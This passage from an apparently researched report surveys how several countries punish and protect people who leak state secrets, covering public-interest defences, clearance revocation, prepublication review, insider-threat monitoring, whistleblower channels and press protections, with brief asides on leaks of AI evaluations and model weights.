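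This definition does not require the state to own the information or to have marked it secret, so in principle it could cover a private company's technology. An official who leaks to a British newspaper, with no foreign power involved, would ordinarily still face the 1989 Act and its two-year maximum. The maximum sentence therefore depends even more on the recipient than it does in the United States.

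### Canada: a defence with a long queue in front of it

Canada's defence is in section 15 of the Government of Canada's *Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act*, in a version in force since 2019. It covers only charges under sections 13 and 14, which apply to people "permanently bound to secrecy", chiefly current and former intelligence staff. Section 14 protects "special operational information", such as the identity of a covert source or the target of an investigation, and carries up to 14 years in prison. The accused has to prove the defence, which works like this:

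1. The accused must have acted in order to reveal a federal offence. They must have reasonably believed that somebody had committed it, was committing it or was about to commit it while working for the Government of Canada.
2. Before disclosing anything, they must have taken the concern, with all the relevant information they had, to their deputy head (the department's most senior official). If that was not reasonably practical, they must have gone to the Deputy Attorney General.
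3. If no response came within a reasonable time, they must have gone to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an independent watchdog, and again received no response within a reasonable time.
4. Only then does the court weigh the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in secrecy. It must consider the seriousness of the alleged offence, the harm or risk of harm, the alternatives the person tried, any urgency, and whether they disclosed more than they reasonably needed to.

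The second and third steps do not apply if the disclosure was necessary to avoid death or grievous bodily harm.

Under the first condition, an officer who reveals a reckless but lawful programme has no defence, even if the programme is more dangerous than many crimes. In a committee hearing recorded by openparliament.ca, an MP questioned an official about leaks on Chinese interference in Canada's 2019 and 2021 elections. The MP quoted only section 15's opening promise that nobody who acted in the public interest is guilty. To use the defence, a leaker in that affair would have had to be exposing a crime by someone acting for Canada, so interference by Beijing alone would not qualify.

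The third step is also odd. Read literally, it leaves the defence available if the agency stays silent, but not if the agency replies promptly with a poor or wrong answer.

Defendants have had few chances to use the defence. According to CTV News' *Former RCMP intelligence official sentenced to 14 years in jail*, the prosecution of Cameron Ortis was the first under the Act to reach trial. This was more than twenty years after Parliament created the defence. Ortis, who ran an intelligence unit in the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, passed secrets to three people of interest to the police and tried to pass them to a fourth. One recipient, Vincent Ramos, headed a company that supplied encrypted phones to organised crime, and Ortis disclosed that a person who had approached one of Ramos's associates was an undercover operator.

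Ortis argued that he had authority to disclose the information, not that he was exposing wrongdoing. He testified that he was trying to lure the targets onto an encryption service that an allied agency had set up to spy on its users. The jury rejected his argument.

In *R. v. Cameron Ortis* (2024), Justice Maranger of the Ontario Superior Court of Justice sentenced Ortis, a former RCMP official convicted of breaching Canada's secrets law, to 14 years. Prosecutors had asked for 22 to 25 years and the defence for seven. Credit for time in custody and on strict bail left seven years and 155 days to serve. The judge found that nobody had paid Ortis and that the motive remained a mystery. Global News' *Ex-RCMP official convicted of breaching secrets law granted day parole* reported that the parole board allowed day parole in February 2026 and extended it that August. Appeals by both sides were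 still pending.

Justice Maranger compared Ortis with Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian intelligence officer who sold secrets to Russia for more than $100,000 and was sentenced to 20 years in prison. Delisle pleaded guilty to communicating secrets to a foreign entity, an offence the public-interest defence does not cover.

### Australia and Israel

David McBride, an Australian army lawyer, gave more than 200 military documents, most of them classified, to journalists at the ABC, the country's public broadcaster. The ABC used them in *The Afghan Files* (2017), a series about alleged unlawful killings by Australian special forces in Afghanistan. A military inquiry later found credible information that Australian soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people.

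McBride sought immunity under Australia's whistleblower law, then withdrew the application after the government objected to the release of evidence. His lawyers next argued that a soldier's oath includes a duty to the public that can override orders. The judge disagreed, and McBride pleaded guilty in November 2023 to theft and to unlawfully giving defence information to others. He received a sentence of five years and eight months, with at least 27 months to serve before parole. An appeal court upheld the sentence in 2025.

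Australian law gives journalists a defence for publishing secrets if they reasonably believe that publication is in the public interest, but the officials who leak to them cannot use it. Prosecutors made a similar distinction in McBride's case. They considered charging one of the ABC reporters but decided in 2020 that the public interest did not require it.

McBride's reasons for leaking make the case harder to judge. He leaked mainly because he believed commanders were unfairly pursuing soldiers over their conduct in battle, but journalists found evidence in the same documents that soldiers had committed murder and gone unpunished. The disclosure therefore served the public in a way he had not intended.

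Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear site near Dimona, took about sixty photographs there, some of them inside an underground plutonium plant. In 1986 he gave the photographs and a detailed account of production to *The Sunday Times* in London. Experts consulted by the newspaper concluded that Israel might have built 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than outsiders had assumed. Israeli agents lured Vanunu to Rome, seized him and took him to Israel. In 1988 a court convicted him of treason and aggravated espionage, although he had given the information to a newspaper in a friendly country. He served his full 18-year sentence, more than eleven years of it in solitary confinement, and has lived under restrictions on travel and on contact with foreigners since his release in 2004.

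Vanunu disclosed that Israel had a large nuclear arsenal it did not acknowledge, a fact its citizens might want to debate. He also disclosed details of how the plant worked, which would have interested another state's weapons programme much more than the Israeli public. A newspaper could have reported the arsenal with far less of this detail.

| Person | Country | Recipient | Result | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
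| Shayler | UK | *The Mail on Sunday* | Convicted (2002) | 6 months |
| Gun | UK | *The Observer* | Case dropped (2004) | None |
| Ortis | Canada | People under investigation | Guilty verdict (2023) | 14 years, under appeal |
| Delisle | Canada | Russia | Guilty plea | 20 years |
| McBride | Australia | ABC | Guilty plea (2023) | 5 years 8 months |
| Vanunu | Israel | *The Sunday Times* | Convicted (1988) | 18 years |
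| Kamm, soldier who copied military files | Israel | *Haaretz* | Guilty plea (2011) | 4½ years, cut to 3½ on appeal |
| Bucur | Romania | Press conference | Convicted; Strasbourg later found a violation | 2 years, suspended |

Vanunu's sentence for talking to a newspaper was nearly as long as Delisle's for selling secrets to Russian military intelligence. Eight cases from five countries are too few to show much of a pattern, but leaking to the press clearly does not guarantee a light sentence.

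### The European Court's test

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including Britain. Article 10 protects free expression but allows restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society", for example to protect national security or confidential information. The court in Strasbourg can find that a state has violated the Convention and award compensation, but it cannot overturn a conviction.

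Its test for leakers comes from the case of Iacob Guja, who ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. As the European Court of Human Rights' *Guja v. Moldova* (2008) recounts, Guja sent a newspaper copies of two letters, one from a senior politician and one from a deputy minister, after the president had called for a fight against corruption. The office dismissed Guja. The European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that this violated Article 10 and awarded €10,000 in damages. Judges now consider six points together:

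- whether the employee had another effective way to raise the matter;
- how strong the public interest in the information was;
- whether the information was authentic;
- how much harm the disclosure caused;
- whether the employee acted in good faith;
- how severe the punishment was.

Unlike Guja, Constantin Bucur disclosed top-secret intelligence material. He worked in the department of the Romanian Intelligence Service that monitored telephone calls. He noticed that the registers, kept in pencil, were incomplete, that the names of telephone owners did not match, and that the service was listening to many journalists and politicians. A superior reprimanded him for raising this. Bucur then went to a member of the parliamentary committee that oversaw the service, who said the committee would do nothing and advised him to hold a press conference. He held one in May 1996 and presented eleven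 cassettes of intercepted calls. A military court gave him a two-year suspended sentence.

In *Bucur et Toma c. Roumanie* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights applied the *Guja* test and found a violation. The Court doubted that complaining further to superiors would have helped, since those superiors were responsible for the interceptions. It also criticised the Romanian courts for refusing to examine whether the top-secret classification was justified or whether the public's interest in knowing outweighed secrecy. The government withheld part of the case file from the Court on grounds of secrecy, which the Court treated as a separate breach of the Convention.

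*Bucur* was easier to decide because Romania never argued in Strasbourg that the disclosure had caused the intelligence service considerable damage. The judges therefore had to weigh only a loss of public confidence against the exposure of apparently illegal surveillance. A leak that revealed both a crime and an active intelligence source would be much harder to judge. Reform since the ruling has been slow. In December 2024, the committee of governments that monitors compliance was still pressing Romania to complete safeguards in its surveillance law, according to the Council of Europe's *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2024).

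The case is also hard to reconcile with *Shayler*. The Strasbourg court faulted Romanian judges for failing to weigh the interests at stake, but the 1989 Act does not provide for an English judge to weigh them at trial. Britain would answer that a court can do so earlier, when an officer challenges a refusal of permission to publish. The Strasbourg court has not settled whether that is enough.

The European Court of Human Rights revised its test in a case about a private company. Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accountancy firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist fourteen corporate tax returns and two covering letters. Another employee had already leaked a far larger set. Luxembourg's courts fined Halet €1,000, reasoning that the documents added nothing essential to the debate and that the harm to PwC outweighed their value. The European court's Grand Chamber disagreed by twelve votes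 to five (Voorhoof, 2023, *Case law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg*).

Under the European Court of Human Rights' ruling in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the public interest in a leak is usually strongest when it exposes illegal acts, weaker when it exposes legal but reprehensible conduct, and weakest when it concerns matters that only provoke controversy about possible harm. Judges must now weigh that interest against all the damage the leak causes, including harm to customers and to the public interest in preventing theft. The Court also accepted that Halet could go straight to the media, because the tax work of his employer, PwC, was lawful and part of its normal business, so there was little point in asking managers to stop it.

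This could matter to employees of AI developers in Europe, because much of what worries them may be legal. An employee who gave a journalist an evaluation showing a hidden danger could cite *Halet* to argue that a private employer's lawful conduct can still justify a disclosure. Counting all the damage would work against someone who posted model weights, because the court could consider what other people might do with them as well as the company's losses.

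### Should one official's judgment ever be enough?

Yochai Benkler, an American legal scholar, proposed a "public accountability defense" in 2014. He argues that security agencies, like all large organisations, make serious mistakes, and that secrecy prevents outsiders from correcting them. The defence would cover leakers who reasonably believed they were exposing a substantial violation of law or a substantial systemic failure, even a legal one. They would also have to take care to avoid serious, imminent harm that outweighed the benefit, and to use a channel likely to inform the public. Benkler's defence is much wider than Canada's, which covers only leaks that expose crimes.

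The Tshwane Principles, which civil society groups and experts published in 2013, do not bind any government. They generally expect an official to try internal or independent channels before going public, unless those channels do not work or the danger is urgent. The official should disclose no more than is reasonably necessary. Under the principles, even someone who fails to meet these conditions should be able to argue at trial that the public interest in disclosure outweighed the interest in secrecy.

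In 2017 the Law Commission, Britain's official law reform body, provisionally concluded that the difficulties of a public-interest defence outweighed its benefits. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Any reform to the law on official secrets must provide robust protection* (2017) rejected that view. In its final report, the Law Commission (2020) instead recommended a statutory defence for anyone, including journalists, charged with unauthorised disclosure under the Official Secrets Act 1989, and an independent commissioner to investigate concerns. Both the subject of the leak and the manner of disclosure would have to be in the public interest, according to The Independent's *Public interest defence must be created for leakers violating Official Secrets Act*.

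Although the commission recommended a public-interest defence, it also wanted Parliament to consider longer maximum sentences for the most serious leaks. Scottish Legal News' *Recommended spy laws include full defence to unauthorised disclosure* adds that prosecutors would no longer have to prove damage when a public servant leaked information. The National Security Act 2023 adopted many of the commission's espionage proposals but did not add the defence.

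Opponents reply that the official who leaks cannot judge alone how much harm the release will do. The same concern supports the American courts' refusal to accept a good motive as a defence. But under a public-interest defence, the court also hears from the government and can convict if the official was wrong. In *Bucur*, the people who controlled the secret were also those accused of abusing it, which shows the weakness of leaving the decision entirely to officials.

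The timing of the trial is a more serious problem, because a court weighs the harm only after the information is out, and a conviction does not bring it back. A generous defence might also encourage leaks by people who wrongly expect to win. Canada addresses this by requiring leakers to go to officials first, but its defence is so narrow as a result that it has barely been tested. Benkler's proposal and the Tshwane Principles rely more on the leaker's restraint. This is plausible for a report on illegal wiretapping but much less so for a weapon design or model weights, where a description of the risk would usually inform the public just as well.

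## What do governments do short of prosecution?

Most government employees who mishandle secrets are never prosecuted. Their agency can revoke their clearance, which often ends their job, on much weaker evidence than a jury would need to convict them. It can also enforce lifelong secrecy agreements and monitor what staff do on its computers. In the United States, people with a clearance can legally report wrongdoing through a few channels, though the agency they complain about keeps much of the control over what happens next.

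### Losing a clearance

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a US Navy submarine base where every job required a clearance. In 1983 the Navy refused him one because of convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, two earlier convictions he had left off his application, and past drinking problems. It then dismissed him. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees, and an official there ruled that the Navy had not justified its clearance decision. In 1988 the Supreme Court sided with the Navy by five votes to three in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

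According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Board could check whether the Navy had followed the dismissal procedures, whether it had actually denied the clearance, and whether a transfer to a non-sensitive job was possible. It could not review whether Egan deserved the clearance. The opinion says that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance" and that officials should grant one only when this is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", so any doubt counts against the employee. In an ordinary dismissal, the agency must show that its case is more likely right than wrong. The justices thought that applying this standard to clearances would resolve doubts in the employee's favor instead.

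Revoking a security clearance is a convenient response to a suspected leak because prosecutors must prove what someone did, whereas an agency need only doubt that the person will keep secrets in future. The employee can normally contest the decision, but only before officials of the executive branch. In Department of the Navy v. Egan, the employee received written reasons, a chance to inspect the evidence and reply, and an appeal within the Navy.

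*Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009), a paper for the Law Library of Congress, argues that Egan was originally about what Congress meant in a statute, but that officials have since cited it as if it gave the president unchecked power over secrets. Courts have nevertheless extended it, even to private employers. National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* describes Dana Johnson's claim that the defence contractor Raytheon monitored and fired him for raising concerns about its work for the Navy. In 2024 an appeals court refused to examine his claims because it could not decide whether Raytheon's reasons were genuine without questioning the Navy's finding that Johnson had broken security rules. One judge dissented, arguing that the doctrine should not shield a contractor accused of retaliation.

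Courts have set some limits. In 2026 another appeals court let a guard at a nuclear facility challenge a ruling that he was unfit for duty, because the ruling concerned his physical and medical fitness, not whether he could keep a secret.

The law is less settled on whether a court can hear a constitutional challenge to a revocation, a question the Trump administration has raised. In March 2025 the president ordered every agency to revoke the clearances of a list of people that included former President Biden and Hillary Clinton. According to ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026), the list also named Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. Zaid received no notice, investigation or appeal.

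Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore Zaid's clearance in December 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* reports that he accepted that courts may not second-guess a security judgment but held that they may review how the government reached it. He found that the revocation was probably retaliation for the clients Zaid had represented, which would violate the First Amendment. The government appealed. Foretek's *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May 2026, the government's lawyer argued that courts could not intervene even if a president revoked someone's clearance for refusing to pay a $1 million bribe. The case was still open in late July.

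The appeal matters to whistleblowers because a lawyer needs a clearance to read a client's classified complaint. If the government's position is right, it can revoke the clearance of any lawyer who causes it trouble.

Revocations linked to alleged leaks have also become more public. In August 2026 a Pentagon spokesman announced on social media that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary and a critic of Trump, had lost his clearance for disclosing classified information about Air Force One to a media outlet. Defense contractors usually first receive a Statement of Reasons, a written notice they can answer with evidence. Zaid, who represents Kendall, said in Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026) that the Pentagon had provided nothing beyond the post and had not identified the information. Kendall denies revealing any secrets.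 Without a stated charge, he has little to rebut, and outsiders can't tell whether he leaked anything.

A divided appeals court held in July 2026 that agencies must follow their own rules when dismissing employees. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had tried to dismiss officers on temporary diversity assignments. Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents* reports that the officers had no right to keep their jobs, but that the agencies' regulations entitled them to seek reassignment and to appeal. The government has asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*.

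### Secrecy agreements and pre-publication review

The secrecy agreement that comes with a US clearance still applies after the holder leaves the job. People with access to the most tightly held intelligence also accept pre-publication review. They must submit writing related to that work, which can include novels, to the government before showing it to a publisher. Reviewers may remove classified information but are not supposed to remove criticism.

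The courts first upheld prepublication review in a case against Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer who planned a book about the agency. The CIA sued in 1972, and a federal appeals court ordered Marchetti to submit his manuscripts. American courts rarely allow the government to censor a text in advance, but the judges reasoned that Marchetti had agreed to this when he took the job. They allowed the CIA to cut only information that was both classified and not already public, and required it to respond within about 30 days. The agency first demanded 339 cuts and later settled for 168, which suggests that its first review was far too strict. The book appeared in 1974 with blank spaces in place of the 168 deleted passages.

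In 1977, Frank Snepp, who had served with the CIA in Saigon, published *Decent Interval*, a critical account of the American evacuation from Vietnam, without submitting it for prepublication review. The government did not claim that the book contained any classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court nevertheless ruled that Snepp had broken a duty of trust, and it awarded the government everything he had earned from the book. It imposed a constructive trust, a remedy that treats money as if the wrongdoer had been holding it for someone else. The majority thought that foreign agencies and sources would stop sharing secrets if each former officer could decide alone what was safe to print. Three justices dissented, objecting that Snepp had revealed nothing confidential.

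Under *Snepp*, the government can sue a leaker it cannot arrest. Edward Snowden had signed secrecy agreements with the CIA and the NSA. He published his memoir, *Permanent Record*, in September 2019 without submitting it to either agency for review, and the government sued that month. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2019, p. 1) sets out two claims for breach of contract and duty, one over the book and one over speeches with visual displays. The government also named the publisher as a defendant so that it could reach the book's proceeds.

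The judge ruled in December 2019 that Snowden was liable. There was no trial, because nobody seriously disputed that he had disclosed the kinds of material the agreements covered. The judge did not have to consider whether the disclosures caused harm or served the public. The Justice Department's *United States Obtains Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction Against Edward Snowden* (2020) puts the final award at more than $5.2 million for the book and 56 speeches, plus a constructive trust over any future income from them. Coffee or Die's *Snowden owes millions* attributes about $4.2 million of this to the book, mostly the publisher's advance.

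The lawsuit left the book on sale, so the public could still read it. The government can win a judgment against someone in Moscow more easily than it can collect money he has already received, although the trust can still capture royalties that an American publisher has yet to pay. The remedy only works against people who earn money by speaking or publishing, so it would have been useless against Jack Teixeira, who posted secrets in a chat group for free.

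Five former officials challenged the whole prepublication review system in *Edgar v. Haines*. According to Justia's *Civil Rights Opinion Summaries*, they argued that the rules gave reviewers "sweeping discretion to suppress speech" and did not tell authors clearly what to submit. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit in 2021, finding the rules a reasonable way to protect secrets and clear enough for authors to follow.

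Authors most often complain about delay. Reviewers who hold a manuscript for months can make a topical book worthless even if they cut nothing, and several agencies may have to review the same manuscript. Officials respond that a fact that looks harmless to the author may identify a source when combined with other facts, and that only the agency holding the secret can check for this.

John Bolton's 2020 memoir shows why both sides feel strongly about prepublication review. After working with Bolton for about four months, a career official concluded that the manuscript no longer contained classified information. The White House then started a second review under a political appointee, who concluded that it still did. That looked like an attempt to delay an embarrassing book until after an election, but a federal judge who examined some of the disputed passages thought that Bolton probably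 had disclosed classified information. Fondacaro (2026) reported in *CIA Demands Navy Vet Delete Entire Manuscript for Book*, an article for the conservative website NewsBusters, that the CIA had told Zachary Young, a Navy veteran, to delete an entire manuscript about his defamation trial against CNN. Much of a trial normally takes place in public, so a demand to delete the whole manuscript is hard to reconcile with the limits in *Marchetti*.

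### Watching people who already have access

A contract does little to stop someone who intends to break it, so the US government also requires programmes to detect and prevent insider threats. After Chelsea Manning copied hundreds of thousands of files in 2010, President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which told every agency with classified computer networks to set up such a programme. A national task force helps agencies do this, and minimum standards issued in 2012 describe what the programmes must contain. Contractors with clearances must now run them too.

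The programmes bring together records that different offices used to keep separately. Access logs show who opened a document and when, and whether they printed it. On classified networks, monitoring software can record keystrokes, capture screens and copy files as the user moves them. Analysts compare this activity with personnel and security records. An employee who starts downloading reports on unfamiliar subjects at night may have a new assignment. If the same person has recently received a disciplinary warning and has large debts, the analysts will probably look more closely.

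Security rules also require cleared staff to report their own foreign travel and contacts, as well as worrying behaviour by colleagues, such as unexplained wealth or attempts to see files they don't need. Automated systems now check clearance holders' criminal and financial records continuously, whereas investigators used to review each holder every five or ten years.

Several agencies, including the CIA and NSA, use polygraphs, which record breathing, sweating and pulse while an examiner asks questions. Agencies value them partly because nervous people confess during the test. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI used polygraphs to look for staff who had talked to reporters, a much broader purpose than catching spies.

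One weakness of monitoring is that the people who run it are insiders too. Nathan Laatsch, who offered secrets to a friendly state, worked in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider-threat unit. Monitoring can also discourage the complaints that agencies say they want, because a monitoring system may not distinguish an analyst who collects documents for an inspector general from one who collects them for a newspaper.

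### How to report a secret problem lawfully

Whether a disclosure is lawful depends mainly on who receives it. An inspector general works inside an agency but has the legal independence to investigate it. The CIA, the NSA and other agencies have inspectors general, as does the intelligence community as a whole. The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee secret programmes. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees and contractors report concerns to these committees through an inspector general.

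The complaint must raise an "urgent concern". This includes a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, and also a false statement to Congress or retaliation for an earlier report. A difference of opinion about policy does not qualify. An analyst who knows of such a problem would proceed as follows:

1. The analyst gives the complaint to an inspector general, using a secure system. Sending it from a home computer would be a security violation, even with the right recipient. A lawyer who helps with the secret parts needs a clearance.
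2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, or to the Director of National Intelligence if it came through the community-wide office. That official has seven days to forward it to the committees and may add comments.
4. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the analyst may still approach the committees. First, though, the analyst must tell the agency head through the inspector general, then obtain and follow instructions on how to make contact securely.

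The last step gives the agency head considerable power. For example, on May 21, 2025, an employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. It alleged that somebody had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons, and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. Bertrand (2026) wrote in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* that the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, first judged that the complaint would be an urgent concern if true. In June she decided that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she could not assess the second. The employee still chose to go to Congress, and needed instructions from Gabbard's office to do so.

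The inspector general's office asked for those instructions at least once a month. The seven-day limit for forwarding a complaint did not apply, because it covers only complaints that an inspector general has found credible. Gabbard gave final approval on January 30, 2026, more than eight months after the complaint. Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, hand-delivered the complaint to Congress three days later, the day *The Wall Street Journal* revealed its existence. Only a small group of congressional leaders could read it, and they had to return it.

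Gabbard's office blamed the delay on the government shutdown and on the complaint's many classified details, which it said required a long legal review. CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026) also cites turnover at the office. Fox wrote that Gabbard told him in December that she had not known about the problem. He also said that he would probably not have treated the complaint as urgent. These points favour Gabbard, and the allegations may well have been wrong. But the law lets an employee take a complaint to Congress even when an inspector general doubts it, and that right is of little use if the office under suspicion can take eight months to explain how to exercise it.

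The employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, then offered to brief lawmakers himself. Gabbard's general counsel replied that Bakaj or his client could face criminal charges if they improperly revealed classified material, according to the Associated Press' *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026). The warning was legally sound, but it came from the office that the second allegation concerned.

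### What protects the person who reports

Despite its title, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not originally protect anyone from retaliation. The main protection came in 2012, when President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19. It forbids agencies to punish intelligence employees for lawful reports, whether by dismissing them or revoking their clearances. Congress enacted similar rules in 2014 and extended them in 2018 to protect contractors' staff from retaliation by their employers.

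That gap mattered to Snowden, who has said that as a contractor he had no safe way to complain. The House intelligence committee disputed this in 2016, saying that the laws at the time protected him and that he had not raised concerns with any oversight official. Snowden was in a weaker position than a government employee, but he could lawfully have gone to an inspector general or the committee itself.

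Someone who suffers retaliation must first use the agency's own review process, which usually includes an investigation by its inspector general. If that fails, they can ask the community-wide inspector general to convene a panel of three inspectors general from other agencies. The panel can recommend that the agency restore the person's job or clearance and pay compensation. In clearance cases, the statute allows damages of up to $300,000 on top of other corrective action.

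The agency head makes the final decision, however, and the statute does not let the employee take the clearance dispute to court. The agency can also defend itself by showing that it would have revoked the clearance anyway, and the reviewers must give its view of the security risk "utmost deference". Whistleblower groups regard this as a right without a proper remedy. The government replies, essentially following *Egan*, that judges and outside boards do not know enough to decide who can safely hold secrets, and that an employee who has reported wrongdoing may still be a risk. The outside panel is meant to be a compromise, and it can have some effect. In 2016 one panel found that the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, had retaliated against a whistleblower, and the agency's director moved to dismiss Ellard.

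Ellard's case is awkward for both sides because the offender was the official to whom NSA staff were supposed to bring complaints. Thomas Drake took his concerns about wasteful NSA programmes to superiors, congressional staff and the Defense Department's inspector general before he talked to the *Baltimore Sun*. The inspector general's investigators found substance in his concerns, but little changed, and Drake was later prosecuted.

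Officials' reply that inspectors general are independent by law and overseen by Congress has become weaker. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Who watches the watchdogs?* that Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general and that his administration put a hold on funding for the council that coordinates their work. The White House says the president may choose who serves in the executive branch. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled the first dismissals unlawful because Trump had not given Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. She declined to reinstate the inspectors general because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again.

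## Can a government stop publication, and can a leak be undone?

Clearance holders sign away part of their right to publish, so the CIA could insist on reading Victor Marchetti's manuscript. Newspapers don't sign such an agreement, and the US government can almost never stop them from publishing a leaked document. The main exception, a 1979 injunction against a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, ended after about six months because a newspaper printed much of the same information. Model weights spread even more easily. When Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, takedown requests removed some copies, but the rest stayed in circulation.

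### Why a publisher is safer than a leaker

Journalists rely on the First Amendment, and on prosecutors' reluctance to test it, because the wording of the Espionage Act does not protect them. Section 793(e) applies to anyone with unauthorised possession of national defense information who passes it on, which seems to include a reporter holding a leaked report. Unlike leakers, publishers have not broken a promise made in return for access. A government that could silence everyone who repeated a secret could also control debate about its own conduct.

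The leading case on prior restraint, an official order that forbids publication in advance, is *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). The *Times* began printing the Pentagon Papers on June 13, 1971, and within days the government obtained a temporary order to stop it. On June 30 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers. Its short unsigned opinion held that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a restraint.

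All nine justices also wrote separately, so the case did not produce one agreed test. Justice Brennan wanted proof that publication would directly and immediately cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea. Justice Stewart asked whether it would surely do direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. Justice White, who voted for the newspapers, warned that they might still be prosecuted for publishing, though the government never charged them.

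The Supreme Court came closer to the question of punishment in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). During a pay dispute between teachers and a Pennsylvania school board, someone illegally recorded a mobile phone call in which a union official talked about blowing off board members' front porches. A radio host, Frederick Vopper, broadcast the recording, and the union officials sued under wiretapping laws. According to Open Casebook's *Communications Privacy Law*, the trial court rejected Vopper's First Amendment defence because those laws applied to everyone regardless of content. The Supreme Court sided with Vopper because he had played no part in the interception, he had obtained the tape lawfully, and the call concerned a public matter.

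*Bartnicki* would help a journalist who received an AI developer's evaluation showing a hidden danger, because the public has an obvious interest in the finding. It would help much less if the journalist received model weights or training methods, since the Court expressly left open whether the same rule covers trade secrets. Two of the six justices in the majority also stressed that the decision was narrow. A journalist who helps a source take the files can't claim to have played no part in obtaining them.

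The prosecution of Julian Assange could have settled whether the Espionage Act applies to publishers. Three of the 18 counts against him concerned only the publication of documents that named people who had helped the United States. When he pleaded guilty to conspiracy in June 2024, Assange told the court he had believed the First Amendment protected his work, but accepted that this argument would be hard to win.

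A guilty plea sets no precedent, so the constitutional question remains open. Press groups worry because national security reporters also encourage sources to hand over secrets. The indictment also alleged that Assange offered to help Chelsea Manning crack a password, which would distinguish him from most reporters, but the publication counts did not depend on that allegation.

### Finding the leaker through the reporter

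Prosecutors who take no action against a publisher can still use a reporter's records to identify the source. Justice Department rules from 2022 largely stopped them from doing so. The exceptions included journalists acting as agents of a foreign power and cases of imminent bodily harm, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Congress never turned these rules into a statute, so a new administration could withdraw them.

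Attorney General Pam Bondi did so in April 2025. Her memo to staff, the Department of Justice's *Updated Policy Regarding Obtaining Information From, or Records Of, Members* (2025), called leaks of sensitive information to the media "illegal and wrong". That overstates the law, because giving a reporter sensitive but unclassified information is generally not a crime.

The Department of Justice's *Policy Regarding Obtaining Information From, or Records of, Members* (2025), the rule that followed in May, once again lets prosecutors demand journalists' records, usually with the Attorney General's approval. Prosecutors should first make all reasonable attempts to get the information elsewhere. For leaks of classified or national defense information, the Attorney General may authorise a subpoena once the affected agency certifies the harm and confirms that the information was properly classified.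 The codified version, *Policy regarding obtaining information from, or records of, members* in the Code of Federal Regulations, also states that the policy creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

On January 14, 2026, FBI agents searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, the *Washington Post* reporter to whom Aurelio Perez-Lugones allegedly passed secrets. They took a phone, two laptops, a recorder, a hard drive and a smartwatch, and reportedly told Natanson she was not the target. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026) describes this as the first search of a reporter's home in a national security leak investigation. Natanson's lawyers said she had used the devices to communicate with more than 1,200 confidential government sources (The Spokesman-Review, *DOJ presses for its own search of Post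 reporter’s phone, laptops*).

The Justice Department wanted a "filter team", made up of its own staff from outside the investigation, to pick out the relevant material. Magistrate Judge William Porter refused on February 24 and decided to review the devices himself. He wrote that seizing all of the reporter's electronic work restrained her First Amendment rights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge bars government from ‘wholesale’ search of Washington Post reporter’s seized devices* (2026). But he did not order the devices returned immediately, because they might contain classified information.

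Porter also faulted prosecutors for leaving the Privacy Protection Act of 1980 out of their warrant application. CBS News' *Judge blocks DOJ from searching Washington Post reporter's phone and laptop* explains that the Act restricts seizures of work material from reporters who are not themselves under investigation. Prosecutors said they omitted it because they believed it did not apply to a search for national security information. Judge Anthony Trenga called that position "untenable" on May 4, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Second judge maintains DOJ can’t search data seized from Post reporter* (2026) reported, and held that the Act barred the government from searching the protected material. In September the Reporters Committee listed no later ruling. The decisions kept investigators from Natanson's other sources, but she had already gone months without her working tools.

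Another attempt to obtain records failed in July 2026, when the government withdrew subpoenas to three *New York Times* reporters who had written about the president's new aircraft. Judge Arun Subramanian told prosecutors that subpoenas are "the last step, not the first step", according to *Trump administration admits legal errors and withdraws subpoenas of 3 NYT reporters* (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026). Prosecutors had also mistakenly sought the phone records of one reporter's mother and two reporters' spouses.

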